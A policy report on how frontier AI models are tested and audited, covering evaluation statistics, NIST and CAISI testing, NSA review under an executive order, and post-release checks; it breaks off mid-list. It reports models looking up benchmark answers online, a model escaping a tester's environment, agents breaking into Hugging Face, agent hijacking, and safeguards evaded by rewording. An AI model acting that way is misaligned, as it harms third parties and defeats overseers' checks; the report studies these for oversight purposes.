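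The intervals overlap considerably, but there could still be a real difference, so the auditor should also compare the results directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37. This means that if the nine successes had fallen at random among the twenty runs, a gap at least this large would have appeared 37% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they call a difference real. The new model may well be better, but this test does not show that it is.

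The auditor could have worked out beforehand how many runs to do. Suppose the true rates are 30% and 60%, and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). The number of runs for each model is then roughly

$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 45%. This comes to about 42. Smaller gaps need many more runs: to tell 30% from 40%, the auditor would need about 356 for each model.

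The auditor would have the same difficulty with a pass mark. If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds at least half the time, the auditor could not say whether either model had reached that point, because both intervals include 50%. Even 356 runs would only show how well the models do on this one exercise. To support a claim about hacking in general, the auditor would need to use many different exercises, for the same reason that NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy.

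A standard therefore has to make the evaluator fix the number of runs in advance. Otherwise a company could stop testing after a lucky streak, or keep going until the result improved. It also has to fix the tools and the token budget. Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and an agent that uses up its allowance partway through a task fails it. The 3 and the 6 in the example could come from the same model, tested with a small budget and then a large one. The evaluator also has to report the uncertainty, because a score of 60% is less certain after ten runs than after a thousand.

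A fixed number of runs would not suit every test, because some agent tasks take hours and cost a lot, and some differences in results are too small to matter. A better rule would require evaluators to state the smallest difference that would change a decision and do enough runs to detect it. Some controls in NIST's security guidance, SP 800-172, contain a blank, such as a time period, that the agency or company using the control must fill in. A testing standard could likewise require a number of runs and a token budget but leave the values to a later document.

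### Cheating, secret questions and secret models

More runs do not help if the model is looking up the answers. CAISI read the records of its own agent evaluations and found that models sometimes reached a correct answer without using the skill under test. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks, NIST reports three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 used a solution from the internet and one in which OpenAI's o3 did so. CAISI found no such cases among the other models it reviewed. A benchmark of programming tasks has a similar weakness, because its tasks are real bugs whose fixes are already public. These few cases would hardly change an average over many tasks, but one of them would lower the invented score of 6 out of 10 to 5. The remedy is to combine a rule about internet access with a requirement that someone read the records of successful runs.

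Keeping the questions secret also helps. On 27 July 2026, NIST launched AITE, a testbed that runs models on data their developers have never seen. Researchers can contribute data, and developers can volunteer their models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the first tests cover quantum science, genomics and video for public safety, and that NIST warned against using results from so few datasets to predict performance elsewhere. The tests also don't cover hacking, and NIST has not presented AITE as a test of dangerous capabilities, so for now auditors can learn more from its method than from its scores.

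Secret test questions create a further problem when the model is also secret, because the evaluator does not want to show the developer the test and the developer does not want to hand over the model. CAISI has signed a research agreement on confidential evaluation with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without giving the analyst a copy. If the approach succeeds, an outside auditor could run a sensitive test on an unreleased model without showing the developer the test or receiving a copy of the model.

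NIST also gets advice from a consortium of outside organisations. MeriTalk reported that NIST planned to convene organisations that build and evaluate highly capable agents as its Task Group 8, which covers the capabilities, monitoring and containment of agents. Members of the group commented on the practices for handling AI incidents that NIST published in October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The consortium also contributes to the zero drafts, as Dunietz notes in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. Consortium members like these know where a test breaks down in practice, but some may also have to undergo audits against the resulting standards, which gives them a reason to prefer lenient ones. Public comments offer a partial check, at least where outsiders can read them. NIST puts comments on the zero drafts on the public record, but CAISI did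 not plan to publish those on AI 800-2.

### Can standards keep up with the models?

The main objection to this route is that standards develop more slowly than models. ISO usually estimates that a standard takes about three years from proposal to publication, and by the time a committee agrees on a test, every leading model may already pass it.

The zero drafts give this objection some support, even though NIST designed them to save time. NIST announced the project in March 2025 and outlined the documentation standard that September in *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025). The first full draft took until July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes further rounds of comment before NIST submits the text, and the formal process can begin only after that. Documentation is also an easier subject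 than testing for dangerous capabilities.

The usual reply is that NIST can publish short guidance first and revise it as models change. Its work on incidents suggests that this is feasible. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 and issued the short practices in October. It had not yet published the workshop's findings, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced on 2 November. The fuller revision of its incident guidance has no deadline. NIST has also revised its vocabulary for attacks regularly, with editions dated 2023 and 2025 before this year's draft.

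Speed has drawbacks, though. CAISI can rewrite its guidance when an administration's priorities change, whereas a consensus standard tends to be more stable because many parties must agree to it. New guidance also does not necessarily become binding quickly, as with the defence suppliers still working to a 2021 text.

Some parts of a testing standard would also last much longer than others. Benchmarks, tools and token budgets go out of date quickly, but statistical methods such as the confidence interval Edwin Wilson published in 1927 will work as well on next year's models as on this year's. A committee could spend its three years on the lasting parts, such as definitions, planning the number of runs and reporting uncertainty, and leave the choice of benchmarks to guidance that NIST revises every year.

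That division depends on NIST finishing its guidance, and NIST has a mixed record of doing so. The report on statistics is final, but the misuse guidance seems to have stalled after its second draft. The comment period for AI 800-2 closed on 31 March 2026, and eight months later CAISI had apparently not issued a final version.

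## How do governments test a model before its release?

Government testers get early access to a model under a voluntary agreement, test it on tasks that matter for national security, and tell the developer what they found. The developer then decides what to change and whether to release the model. CAISI runs these tests in the United States, sometimes together with UK AISI. Its recent public reports mainly cover Chinese models that were already available, so they show more about the testing method than about how the newest American models performed before release.

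### The agreements

The first two agreements date from 29 August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to a framework for giving the institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the agreements as not legally binding.

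Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements with CAISI, on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five developers taking part, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier developer now was. Anthropic took part despite its dispute with the rest of the government. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in March, and two lawsuits were still unresolved.

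The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and other research. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and testing can take place in classified settings. Classified work presumably lets testers use weapons questions they could not show to most company staff, but it makes the results harder to publish. NIST reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That total seems to include assessments after release, but NIST does not give a breakdown. Its announcement does not specify a minimum access period. Executive Order 14409 has a separate 30-day access period for the models it covers.

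The Commerce Department removed its announcement within a week, without explanation. In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) found on 11 May that the link led to an error message, and later to CAISI's site. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick to justify the removal. The agreements seem to have remained in effect, since CAISI kept testing American models that summer.

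### From early access to feedback

When a developer offers CAISI a model that is almost ready for release, the testers first need to know which version they are getting. Developers usually train a commercial model to refuse dangerous requests, then add software that blocks suspicious questions and answers. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model refuses to attempt a hacking task, the testers don't learn whether it could have succeeded, yet an attacker who gets past the safeguards will have whatever ability the model has.

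A model tested with "reduced" safeguards can still have many of them in place. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI measured the American models' abilities with the outer software switched off but the trained refusals still active, so some refusals may have lowered the scores. For separate tests of safeguards, it used the public versions of the American models.

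The testers also decide which dangers to look for. CAISI's official tasks focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. Hacking is probably the easiest of these to test directly, because a computer can check whether an attack on a practice system worked. Biology is harder to test. For GLM-5.2, CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive biological questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were accurate, so a model that gave detailed nonsense could score as badly as one that gave real help. Measuring how much a model helps a person requires an uplift study, and NIST has only draft guidance for these.

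The testers then run the model on the tests, one of which is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a network of about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers give the model initial access and an instruction to attack, then let it work alone within a limit of 100 million tokens and record how many steps it completes. They gave Kimi K3 ten attempts.

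UK AISI also uses shorter tasks that each test a particular hacking skill, at four levels of difficulty. The two kinds of test complement each other, because a model could have every skill an attack requires and still lose track of its plan halfway through.

Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer. A summary may later appear in the company's system card or a government report, or the results may never be made public.

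### What the published tests found

CAISI has published at least five assessments of Chinese models since September 2025. Most compare the model with American ones on the same tasks.

| Model and date of report | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind on performance, cost, security and adoption |
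| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Eight capability benchmarks and a test of political censorship | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Nine capability benchmarks, plus tests of safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Overall ability similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
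| Kimi K3, July 2026, with UK AISI | One hacking benchmark and The Last Ones | Well behind the leading American models at hacking |

The figures for the first report come from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and the CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

To work out that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school examinations. Like the one in NIST's report on statistics, it estimates ability and difficulty together, with models in place of students and tasks in place of exam questions. The chance that model $i$ solves task $j$ is

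$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and compared DeepSeek's ability with the trend among leading American models.

CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has $10^{460/400}$, or about 14, times DeepSeek's odds. On a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

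A single figure for ability gives mathematics the same weight as hacking. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of school mathematics competition problems, close to GPT-5.5's 100%. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, it scored an estimated 32%, against GPT-5.5's 71%. Someone deciding whether the model makes cyberattacks easier would need the hacking comparison.

The same evaluation shows why an outside tester is useful. In DeepSeek's own results, its model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. In CAISI's results, which included tests that DeepSeek could not have trained on, it was level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI's official tasks include promoting American dominance in AI standards, which could give it a reason to find that Chinese models lag. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own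 scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result favourable to DeepSeek, whose V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

The reports on Chinese models also contain some of the few recent government figures for American ones. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, GPT-5.5 at 40.7%, Opus 4.8 at 38.1% and GLM-5.2 at 21.4%. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%, a gap that could be due to chance. A tester who had used only the puzzles would have missed Mythos Preview's clear lead on ExploitBench.

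The joint test of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, is the nearest recent example of a published test before release. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, launched it on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy, by 27 July. The testers reported on 23 July. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%. Four publicly released American or other closed models had already completed it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

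The testers concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, and the designers had made sure the attack could be completed. On a real company's network, completing the attack might be impossible, or staff might notice the intruder partway through.

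Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. CAISI's own report on GLM-5.2 gave that model 21.4% on the same benchmark. Kimi K3 ranks higher with either score, but if the pass mark were 23%, the verdict on GLM-5.2 would depend on which score was used.

The results of safeguard tests depend even more on how the tester asks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. It then gave the model ten tasks that involved building attacks step by step, without that open malice, and the model never refused. A report based only on the 30 requests would have made the safeguards look fairly good.

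### Why this is an evaluation and not yet an audit

CAISI's reports compare models with one another. They show that GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but not whether a model that capable needs stronger protection before release. An auditor needs a requirement set in advance, and no government has published a level of hacking ability at which a developer must withhold a model from release.

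The tests also cover few dangers, often under time pressure. The report on Kimi K3 came out a week after the launch. UK AISI and CAISI called their results preliminary, and they ran only selected tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability is based on one benchmark of 41 tasks, all involving flaws in the same piece of browser software. Early access to an American model may allow more thorough testing, but a company with a launch date has little reason to wait for the testing to finish.

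Even a thorough test of a model's abilities would not show what it does without instructions. According to Khanna, who cites press reports and a security company's blog, Kimi K3 escaped from an outside tester's environment in August and reached the open internet. The July assessment measured how well the model attacked a network when told to, and was not designed to test whether it would break out of a test to reach its goal.

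Testers often check only whether an agent finished its task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that might book a flight correctly but make a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads all the steps would notice. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world.

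Testing a model also can't show what the developer did with it afterwards. The developer might train it further, or set the outer filters more loosely than planned. Staff might see a bad result and decide not to tell their managers. An auditor would have to compare the tested version with the released one and read the records of the decision to release.

A government test could supply evidence for an audit. For example, a developer's safety policy might promise stronger protection for any model that completes a simulated network attack in more than half its attempts. CAISI could measure the success rate. An auditor could then check whether the developer applied its rule and whether the promised protection existed and worked.

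### Have the tests changed any products?

The best evidence comes from Britain. Transformer reported that OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities found by UK AISI in the system cards for their models. The developers evidently took the findings seriously enough to report them and had a chance to act on them before or soon after release. But listing a vulnerability does not mean it was fixed. A new filter can easily block some weaknesses, while others return as soon as an attacker rewords the request.

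There is less evidence for CAISI, since those system cards list nothing it found. NIST says the agreements help drive "voluntary product improvements" but gives no examples in its announcement. CAISI may have focused on measuring abilities and so had few vulnerabilities to report.

There is also only weak evidence that CAISI's tests affect government decisions. The export controls of June 2026 changed who could use Anthropic's models, but there is little sign that CAISI's test scores determined those changes.

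Kimi K3 is a clearer case of a finding with no visible effect. The testers reported on 23 July that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, and Moonshot still released the model later that month, according to Khanna. Moonshot, a Chinese company, is not among the five American developers with announced CAISI agreements. Fixing the safeguards would also have achieved less than for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, because people who download a model's weights can remove its safeguards. For open models, the more realistic benefit of a government test may be to warn network defenders.

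The June halt to CAISI's public reports was to last while the administration put the new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The article relays a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, released a letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that high-quality research from CAISI's experts helps American developers of models and benchmarks compete.

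CAISI still published its reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, but Khanna complained that it had stopped publishing findings on censorship. The previous December, CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, compared with 7% in English. The GLM-5.2 report has no comparable section.

To settle whether testing improves products, a government tester would have to retest a model after the developer repairs it and publish both results. Publishing more scores alone would not be enough. The tester could report how many attack attempts succeeded before and after the repair without revealing how the attack works.

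## What part do the security agencies play?

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks developers to share those models before release. The NSA cannot use the order to block a release. The Commerce Department has a separate power to restrict exports, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026. The White House has kept the detailed rules of the review secret, so most public knowledge of them comes from unnamed sources.

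### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the order Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives the main work to the departments of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security. War acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The departments had 60 days to complete two tasks.

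One task under the order was to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The order contains no score or sample task. The threshold is probably the nearest thing the US government has to an audit requirement for hacking ability, but crossing it only leads to a request for access. The order does not require any safeguards for a covered model, and an auditor without a security clearance could not use the threshold as a criterion.

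The other job was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to get the model early. The partners are meant to help protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

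The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. A developer that planned to give partners a model on 1 February and launch it on 1 March would give the government access to it on 2 January at the earliest.

The three departments must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI. At the most important step, the NSA's director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, other War Department officials, but need not consult NIST.

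The wording of that step is unclear. After a sentence about setting the threshold and sharing assessments with developers, the order says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", which, read literally, seems to refer to the choice of threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) interprets the determination as deciding which models meet the threshold, while the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) interprets it as deciding when to share the assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the standard and applies it.

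A developer can refuse access to its model but can't refuse the designation, as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, points out. The NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model that its developer withheld, so a designation against a company's wishes is more likely after release.

The clause ruling out mandatory licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, which another section preserves.

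An earlier draft had a 90-day access period. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. David Sacks called the change to 30 days a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases, according to Breaking Defense.

### A finished framework that stayed secret

The government has confirmed little beyond the framework's existence. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an unnamed White House official told reporters it was complete by the August deadline. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the official argued that the government did not have to publicise everything that was unclassified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports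 that they had not seen details of the final version before a White House briefing on 4 August.

Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes the framework's contents, citing unnamed people briefed on the meetings that day. They said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in the review.

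Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions close to public release. That makes the tested model more like the one people will use, but leaves the developer less time to fix what the testers find.

The framework, as Defense One also reports, excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration may want to avoid burdening open developers. But a check before release is more valuable for a capable open model than for a closed one, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or add filters after launch, while nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

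Only participating companies would get the details of the White House's AI framework, according to three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that companies that officials did not brief may decline to take part because they know too little about the terms. Critics warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

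It is also unclear how much of the programme is operating. In August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said publicly that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and was talking to frontier developers. He did not name the companies or say whether any had shared an unreleased model. Defense One points out that "access" could also mean using a released model through a company's own service.

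### The release decisions of summer 2026

The government's two known interventions in releases began before it had finished the framework. One was the export-control order against Anthropic. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report to Congress on 9 July, confirms that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The shutdown is usually said to have lasted nineteen days, a figure that appears in De Mooy's commentary *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026).

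The NSA was among those affected, and parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, Defense One reports. The decision was made elsewhere in the government, although the NSA has the main role in judging models under the order.

The other intervention was the staged release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy describes a two-week period of restricted access, and Defense One dates the public release to July. De Mooy argues that the government relied on pressure rather than a legal basis, and that companies probably thought resisting would be worse for them than complying. This is De Mooy's interpretation, as neither company's reasoning is public. The episode still shows that the order does not specify when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out.

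### Who sets criteria, who tests and who decides

The order added to several existing channels. One is the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. The taskforce lets CAISI draw on other agencies' classified knowledge but has no power over a model's release.

The NSA has its own centre for AI security, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, summarised by the Congressional Research Service, directs the NSA to work with industry through this centre (under its earlier name) to protect data centres and advanced AI. The work could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. The centre also helped write the incident practices that NIST published in October. Its role under the memorandum is mainly to protect AI systems from attack, whereas the executive order's benchmark measures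 how well a model can attack others.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, on 4 October, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). It told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December, its members met the companies that signed the Accord and set dates for carrying it out.

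| Body | Sets criteria | Tests models | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Classified cyber threshold, with Treasury and CISA | Probably, using the classified benchmark | Which models are covered |
| CAISI, with the TRAINS Taskforce | Voluntary guidance | Yes, under voluntary agreements | Nothing binding |
| The NSA's security centre | Guidance, jointly with other agencies | Joint tests with industry are possible | Nothing binding |
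| Super Intelligence Force | Dates for carrying out the Accord | No known role | White House coordination, with no known legal power over releases |
| Commerce Department export officials | Export rules | No known role | Who may receive a restricted model |
| Developer | Its own safety policy | Yes | Release, unless the law restricts it |

Clayton's several jobs weaken one of the order's checks. The order requires the NSA's director to consult certain officials about covered models, and it presumably included the national cyber director to bring in a view from outside the NSA. Clayton is currently the acting cyber director, but he also oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence.

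### Why use classified tests?

The best argument for involving the NSA is that it knows things civilian testers do not. The agency has been testing a version of Anthropic's Mythos on the defences of American military networks, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Defense One. It has also examined how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Because the NSA works with real, defended networks, it is better placed to judge whether a model that succeeds in an undefended simulation, like the one used for Kimi K3, would also succeed against a defended network.

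Hickok (2026) criticises the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Keeping the threshold secret also prevents developers from tuning a model to score just under it.

These are good reasons to classify the questions, the methods and some of the results, but much weaker reasons to hide how long a review lasts, who takes part or how a company can object, because none of those details would help anyone build a cyberattack or cheat on the benchmark.

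The NSA has expertise, but it also has an interest in the outcome. It wants to use the models it assesses, and models that can find weaknesses in foreign networks are useful to a spy agency. In product safety terms, that makes it a second party. There is no public evidence that this interest has affected a designation, but someone deciding how widely a model should be available might still want a second opinion from a tester with no plans to use it.

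### What could go wrong without an outside check?

Suppose the NSA designated any model that completed a simulated attack in at least five of ten attempts. These numbers are invented, since the real threshold is classified. About 37% of the time, the NSA would wrongly designate a model whose true success rate was 40%, and about 17% of the time it would miss one whose true rate was 60%. The NSA's staff surely understand this problem and may do many more runs, but an outsider can't find out how many they do, or whether they gave the model enough tokens and suitable tools.

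The Federation of American Scientists argues that no expert outside the process is in a position to catch such errors. The order does involve other agencies, and if Axios' sources are right, several offices share the review, so they may catch some mistakes. However, all of these officials work for the same administration, and the NSA's director must consult them but doesn't need their agreement.

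The order lacks other checks on government decisions. Hickok notes that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that the public cannot comment on the criteria, as it usually can when federal agencies set standards, and that developers may not know in advance whether a model will qualify.

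The choice of trusted partners creates a risk of favouritism as well as error. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use this choice against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this more than a theoretical worry, though it does not show that politics has influenced the choice of partners.

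The benchmark also covers only hacking. A model that was mediocre at cyberattacks but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall below the threshold. The framework, as Axios' sources describe it, refers to "national security risks", which might include biology, but neither developers nor the public can tell without a definition. CAISI's voluntary tests cover biological and chemical risks, so the larger gap is in the powers and deadlines attached to those tests.

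Even a voluntary review can become hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray expects that if most companies take part, participation may become an informal standard of care, and a company that stays out could suffer for it. De Mooy suggests that companies could advertise having completed the 30-day review. The order does not require the government to pass or fail a model, so a dangerous model could complete the review, and customers might still take that as evidence of safety.

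The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of the most capable models in federal systems gives hackers an attractive target. The access logs and secure storage that Axios describes should reduce the risk of a breach, but each additional reviewer increases it.

### What would the proposed repairs cost?

De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold and keeping the test methods classified. Export control has long worked this way. Governments published limits, such as the length of an encryption key or the performance of a computer chip, so that companies could tell whether the rules covered them, but kept their assessment methods secret.

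For AI, the simplest published threshold is based on the computing power used in training. De Mooy reports that earlier federal policy and the draft Great American AI Act both set it at 10²⁶ operations. A developer can estimate a model's total before training starts, and the government can check it without running the model. Publishing such a threshold would cost almost nothing and could shorten reviews, because fewer companies would have to ask whether they qualified.

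But compute is a poor measure of danger. As training methods improve, companies can reach the same ability with less compute, and training after the main run can add hacking skill with a small fraction of the original amount. De Mooy would therefore use compute only to select models for testing. The government could also describe the relevant abilities in general terms, such as completing an attack on a company network without human help. UK AISI and CAISI have already published more detail than that about their own test network. Companies might try to stay just below any published threshold, so officials would have to update it regularly.

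The Federation of American Scientists proposes putting federally funded research and development centres between AI developers and the cleared federal agencies, which would still make the final decision. These centres are research organisations that work mainly for the government under long-term contracts. The Federation's examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centres have secure facilities and cyber experts, and limits on their outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money.

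The federation concedes that this would take more time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts and staff. The delay could be a bigger problem than the cost. If a centre spent ten days on its own tests before the NSA began, it would use up a third of the access period. Lengthening the period would raise the same objection that defeated the 90-day draft. A centre could save time by checking the benchmark in advance, including its number of runs and error rates, and retesting only a sample of models alongside the NSA.

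This would probably catch technical mistakes better than political ones. The centres are independent of AI companies, but the Department of War would select them, and the NSA is part of that department. Their findings might also remain classified. Congress could address some of these problems by requiring the centres to report disagreements with the NSA to the congressional intelligence committees, which can already receive classified information. That would add little delay, because the centres could report after the decision.

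The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations with early access and finds no published rules for choosing them. Criteria based on what an organisation does, such as running a power grid or maintaining widely used software, would reveal little of use to an attacker. Writing them would take few resources, but judging by NIST's record with its other drafts, a final version could take a year or more. NIST could issue short interim criteria first.

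De Mooy would also set a firm time limit, after which a developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power. Developers would get written reasons and a right of appeal. Companies could plan their launches with more confidence, but the government would need enough testers to finish on time. Without them, a dangerous model could be released before anyone had finished testing it.

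## What is audited after release and during training?

Most outside checks during a model's training or after its release happen because the developer invites them. In 2026, OpenAI let outsiders investigate an incident involving its agents, and both OpenAI and Anthropic began letting evaluators work inside their companies. Federal guidance from October advises developers to use external auditors, but no agreed standard specifies how often auditors should return or what developers must show them.

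### Why one check is not enough

A developer can change a model a good deal without giving it a new name. The developer may train the model further, connect it to email or a company's files, or let it work alone for days instead of minutes. Customers also find uses that the testers never considered.

CAISI, for example, had early access in 2025 to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws and at first thought they were useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. A test of the underlying model's abilities would probably have missed the flaws, because they were in the product around the model. OpenAI lists the work among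 collaborations that improved its security, which is better evidence of CAISI's effect on a product than NIST's own announcement provides.

Some failures appear only when a model works for a long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

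Models that are never released can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology, during a test of their hacking ability. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. A rule requiring an audit before every release would not have covered that prototype.

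Other developers have had similar trouble. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by an executive of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. The columnist's own tally exceeds 80 incidents.

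### What should trigger a new audit?

A standard could require a new audit, or a partial one, after any of these events:

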